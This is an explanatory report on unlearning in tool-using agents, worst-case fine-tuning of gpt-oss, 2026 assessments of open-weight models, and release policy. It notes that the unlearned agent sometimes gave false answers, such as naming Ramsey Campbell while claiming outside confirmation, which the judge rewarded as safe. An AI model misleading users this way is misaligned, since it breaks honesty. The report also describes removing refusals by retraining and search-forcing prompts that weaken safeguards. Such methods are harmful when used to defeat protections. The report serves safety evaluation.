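| It found information about the target but didn't give the answer | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| It found the answer and repeated it | −2.0 | −1.1 |

Training on this group pushes the model strongly towards refusing and away from repeating the answer. It also pushes the model very slightly towards an unsuccessful search. The judge penalised that run, but GRPO rewards runs relative to the rest of their group, and the other two searches were worse.

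If all four runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. This is a problem when an agent leaks the answer every time, so Chen and colleagues try to include at least two safe answers, such as "I do not know", and two runs without tools in each group of forget runs.

The change to the weights comes from minimising this loss:

L = −average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) + β · KL

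ρ is the probability the model now gives a run, divided by the probability it gave before the update. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, the refusal in the example would bring no further benefit once its probability had risen by 20%. This limits how much a single group can change the model. The last term, KL, measures how far the model's responses have drifted from those of the Stage 1 model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The penalty helps preserve the model's general abilities and the forgetting from Stage 1.

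### What Stage 2 achieved

On RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, Stage 2 lowered the Qwen-3-4B agent's forget score from 68.6 to 47.5, close to the 44.6 that the unlearned model scored without tools. Results followed the same pattern on the other models and on the *Harry Potter* questions from MUSE.

| Benchmark and model | With tools, before Stage 2 | With tools, after Stage 2 | Without tools, before Stage 2 |
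|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 68.6 | 47.5 | 44.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.7 | 41.5 | 35.1 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 86.0 | 33.8 | 28.3 |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 29.8 | 15.8 | 9.7 |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.9 | 22.4 | 10.0 |

In every row except the last, the agent revealed less after Stage 2 than the original model did from memory alone. But Stage 2 was less effective on direct questions than the overall scores suggest. The Qwen-3-4B agent still scored 58.3 on these questions after Stage 2, slightly more than the original model scored without tools (55.2).

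Simpler training helped less. Starting from the same unlearned model, Chen and colleagues trained one version to answer forget questions with a fixed refusal, which scored 59.9, and another to prefer the best of several runs to the worst, which scored 58.1. Stage 2 took longer than either, but only about two hours on a server with four consumer graphics cards.

The agent's other abilities declined modestly. Its score on neighbouring facts fell from 60.6 to 55.8. On 40 tasks with kinds of tools not used in its training, it got 35 right, compared with 37 before Stage 2.

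The main scores may overstate how well the method works, because the agent seems to have trained on the same forget questions that the test used. Chen and colleagues checked for this with one target, Stephen King. When they trained on 28 questions and tested on 19 others, the score fell from 52.6 to 36.8, a difference of only about three answers.

They also replaced several of the search tools with others of the same type, without retraining the model. With the new tools, the forget score was 64.0 before Stage 2 and 46.7 after, so the model hadn't merely learned to avoid particular tools. Real users could make bigger changes, such as adding a memory or a collection of long documents.

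A harder test added five instructions that told the agent to search, and each made it use a tool on every forget question. The average score across the five was 76.5 before Stage 2 and 50.6 after it. The most effective instruction raised the Stage 2 agent's score from 47.5 to 59.6. The agent had therefore learned, to some extent, to hold back what it had read, but a user could weaken this just by changing the prompt.

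### Where the method falls short

After Stage 2, the agent still used a tool on 63.6% of forget questions, down from 76.6%. The forget score covers only the final response, but whoever runs the agent can also read its search results. If the agent finds the right page and then refuses to discuss it, the user can open the page. This hardly matters for a fact about a novelist, but when technical material is hard to find, choosing the right search may be a large part of the agent's help.

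Some of the agent's safe answers were also false. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, the agent searched a film database after Stage 2 and named Ramsey Campbell, claiming that "external knowledge" confirmed this. The answer counts as a success because it doesn't reveal that H. P. Lovecraft wrote the book, but it would mislead an honest user. A developer should count refusals and false answers separately.

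Chen and colleagues didn't test the method on hazardous knowledge, where it would probably be harder to apply. Their forget questions have short reference answers, so a judge can compare each response with the right name or place. A judge of hazardous answers would need to recognise a dangerous detail in unfamiliar wording. Even on easy subjects, the choice of judge made a large difference. The judge they used gave rewards with the same sign as human raters in 83.3% of a sample of runs. Training with two other judges, which agreed with people less often, gave final forget scores of 53.1 and 60.0 instead of 47.5.

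A data-filtered model might also find it harder to learn what to avoid, since it may not recognise hazardous material when it sees it.

For an open-weight model, the most serious omission in these tests is further training. The user could change the prompts and tools but not the weights, so nobody knows how long the effect of Stage 2 would last if someone trained the model again. Results for related methods are discouraging. Tse and colleagues report that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has been enough to break leading unlearning methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking also wore off quickly under further training.

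Users could even remove the protection by accident, because adapting a model to their own data is a normal use of open weights. Before release, a developer should train copies of the model on harmless text and on text about the removed topic, then test each copy with tools.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a similar test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. Both versions could browse the web.

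The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. The altered model fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

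Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to browsing and to the loss of refusals. This supports the argument about open weights, because a user can add browsing and remove refusals.

Browsing helped little on the cybersecurity tests. The agent didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. OpenAI had blocked sites with published solutions to the challenges, so this result only measures how much general reference material helps. The altered model scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test. Neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints.

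OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but wouldn't significantly advance them. The comparison with other open-weight models is biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training. But gpt-oss could also look safer than it is, because the agents had fairly simple tools and Wallace and colleagues didn't try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Although gpt-oss scored below o3, o3 wasn't OpenAI's best system, and by then the company was already treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology.

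The study also includes a small test of filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but hadn't done this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the reduction had no obvious effect. However, a model can still learn a fact from the half that remains, so this result is weak evidence about the much stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

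### Open-weight models in 2026

The reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't apply to newer models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model about six months older, and its cybersecurity ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

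GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to work as an agent to develop software exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models that CAISI tested.

A month later, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, report a score of 32% on a test of exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, the average attempt reached these points:

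| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. A real network would be harder, because this one had no defenders and was built with a route through it. Still, a year earlier gpt-oss had failed on every simulated network when given no hints. The networks were different, but the change is large enough to make the 2025 result a poor guide to what open-weight models can do now.

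The gap between open and closed models may also be smaller for an attacker than these scores suggest. CAISI and UK AISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an offensive task.

Neither assessment repeats what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals trained away, and its test of sensitive biology questions scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. The assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cybersecurity. So neither assessment shows how much biological help an altered version of the model could give with a good search tool.

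### Releasing a model after removing knowledge

Some people argue that developers should remove the most dangerous knowledge from a model and then publish its weights. Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because users can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it retrieves, so they recommend combining filtering with other defences.

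Filtering withstands retraining better in some models than in others. The text models in *Deep Ignorance* stayed noticeably behind after long retraining on the missing subject, while protein models regained nearly all their lost ability for less than $80. Righetti and colleagues conclude that when the weights and the data are both public, filtering a biological AI model slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

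Casper and colleagues observe that, in published results, filtering seems to work when it covers a whole area of science or engineering, but not when it targets a general tendency, such as toxicity, or a very narrow scientific topic. They consider it an open question whether filtering can separate knowledge of attacking computers from knowledge of defending them. If it can't, this position offers little protection against the abilities that the 2026 assessments measured.

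The case for removal is therefore strongest when the missing knowledge is hard to find online and hard to work out from what the model retains. A developer who relies on removal to justify releasing a model needs to show that users who can search the web and train the model further do noticeably worse with it than with an unfiltered model.

### Releasing it in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which cannot be undone. In a staged release, a few outside testers use the model first, then customers use it on the developer's servers, and the developer publishes the weights last, if at all. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards. They would allow full release of models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious retraining, and would suspend the release of models that cross a red line.

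The framework's example is GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings because of its potential for misuse. Z.ai then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

In the early stages of a release, the developer can study what happens when people connect the model to their own tools. If they make requests that its tests didn't anticipate, the developer can still change the model or cancel the release. The developer can also give companies time to fix security flaws that the model can find.

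But a hosted stage tests the model with its safeguards in place, and people with bad intentions have a reason to wait for the weights. A month of hosting without incident is therefore weak evidence that releasing the weights will be safe. Before that release, the developer needs to run a worst-case test like OpenAI's. It should repeat the test if it changes the model's training or its ability to use tools, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

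### Withholding the weights

*Beyond the Binary* takes the firmest view, that developers shouldn't release a model at all if they can't do so safely. It supports open release in other cases, with decisions based on specific tests rather than general principles.

Withholding a model's weights keeps the search limits, screens and account checks in force, which no form of removal does. It also lets the developer correct mistakes. If an agent can look up most of what a filter removed, keeping control of the agent may be worth more than the filter.

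Withholding a model's weights hurts people who would have used them well. A hospital may need to run a model on its own computers to keep patient records private, and some safety research depends on access to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* could compare methods of tampering only because its researchers had full control of their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the main policy challenge as keeping these benefits while managing the distinctive risks of open weights. One approach it describes is to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists.

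How much withholding improves safety also depends on what other developers do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) examines whether access controls restrict the people who cause the most concern. If GLM-5.2 is typical, an open-weight model may match today's closed models within four to six months, so withholding would delay an attacker by about that long. That could be enough time to repair a software flaw, but not to build a national system for checking DNA orders.

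Anthropic favours rules that become stricter as models become more capable. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* calls this approach coherent but incomplete, because two equally capable models can warrant different decisions. One might offer nothing that people can't already get elsewhere, while the other is the first of its kind. Similarly, withholding a filtered model protects few people if an unfiltered model of equal ability is already public.

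Tse and colleagues would set a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's safeguards can reduce the risk. They would also judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could make it do after further training. Judging it this way matters most for a filtered model, which may score far below the threshold in a closed-book test but much closer to it with tools.

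### Controls that don't depend on the model

Some safeguards work regardless of what the weights contain or which tools the user adds. For example, a DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop a dangerous one without knowing whether the customer used a filtered model, an unfiltered one or a textbook. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in defences of this kind. They expect even small open-weight models could reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continues at a similar pace.

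In February 2026, US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, calls this the most significant policy development of the period reviewed in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Until the bill becomes law, though, developers can't rely on any controls it would create.

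Cyberattacks have no step equivalent to the DNA order. The best defence against them is to find and repair flaws before attackers use them, and open-weight models can help. Defenders can adapt such a model and run it on their own systems without sending sensitive code to another company. Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on how quickly defenders can install repairs. A large software company may do so in days, while a small hospital may take months.

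Tse and colleagues include these defences in the release decision. In their framework, a model is too dangerous to release when its abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use create more risk than society can absorb. Better DNA checks or faster software repairs could therefore make it reasonable to release a model that would be too dangerous today. But a developer in a country with strict DNA checks is also releasing the model to people in countries that have none.
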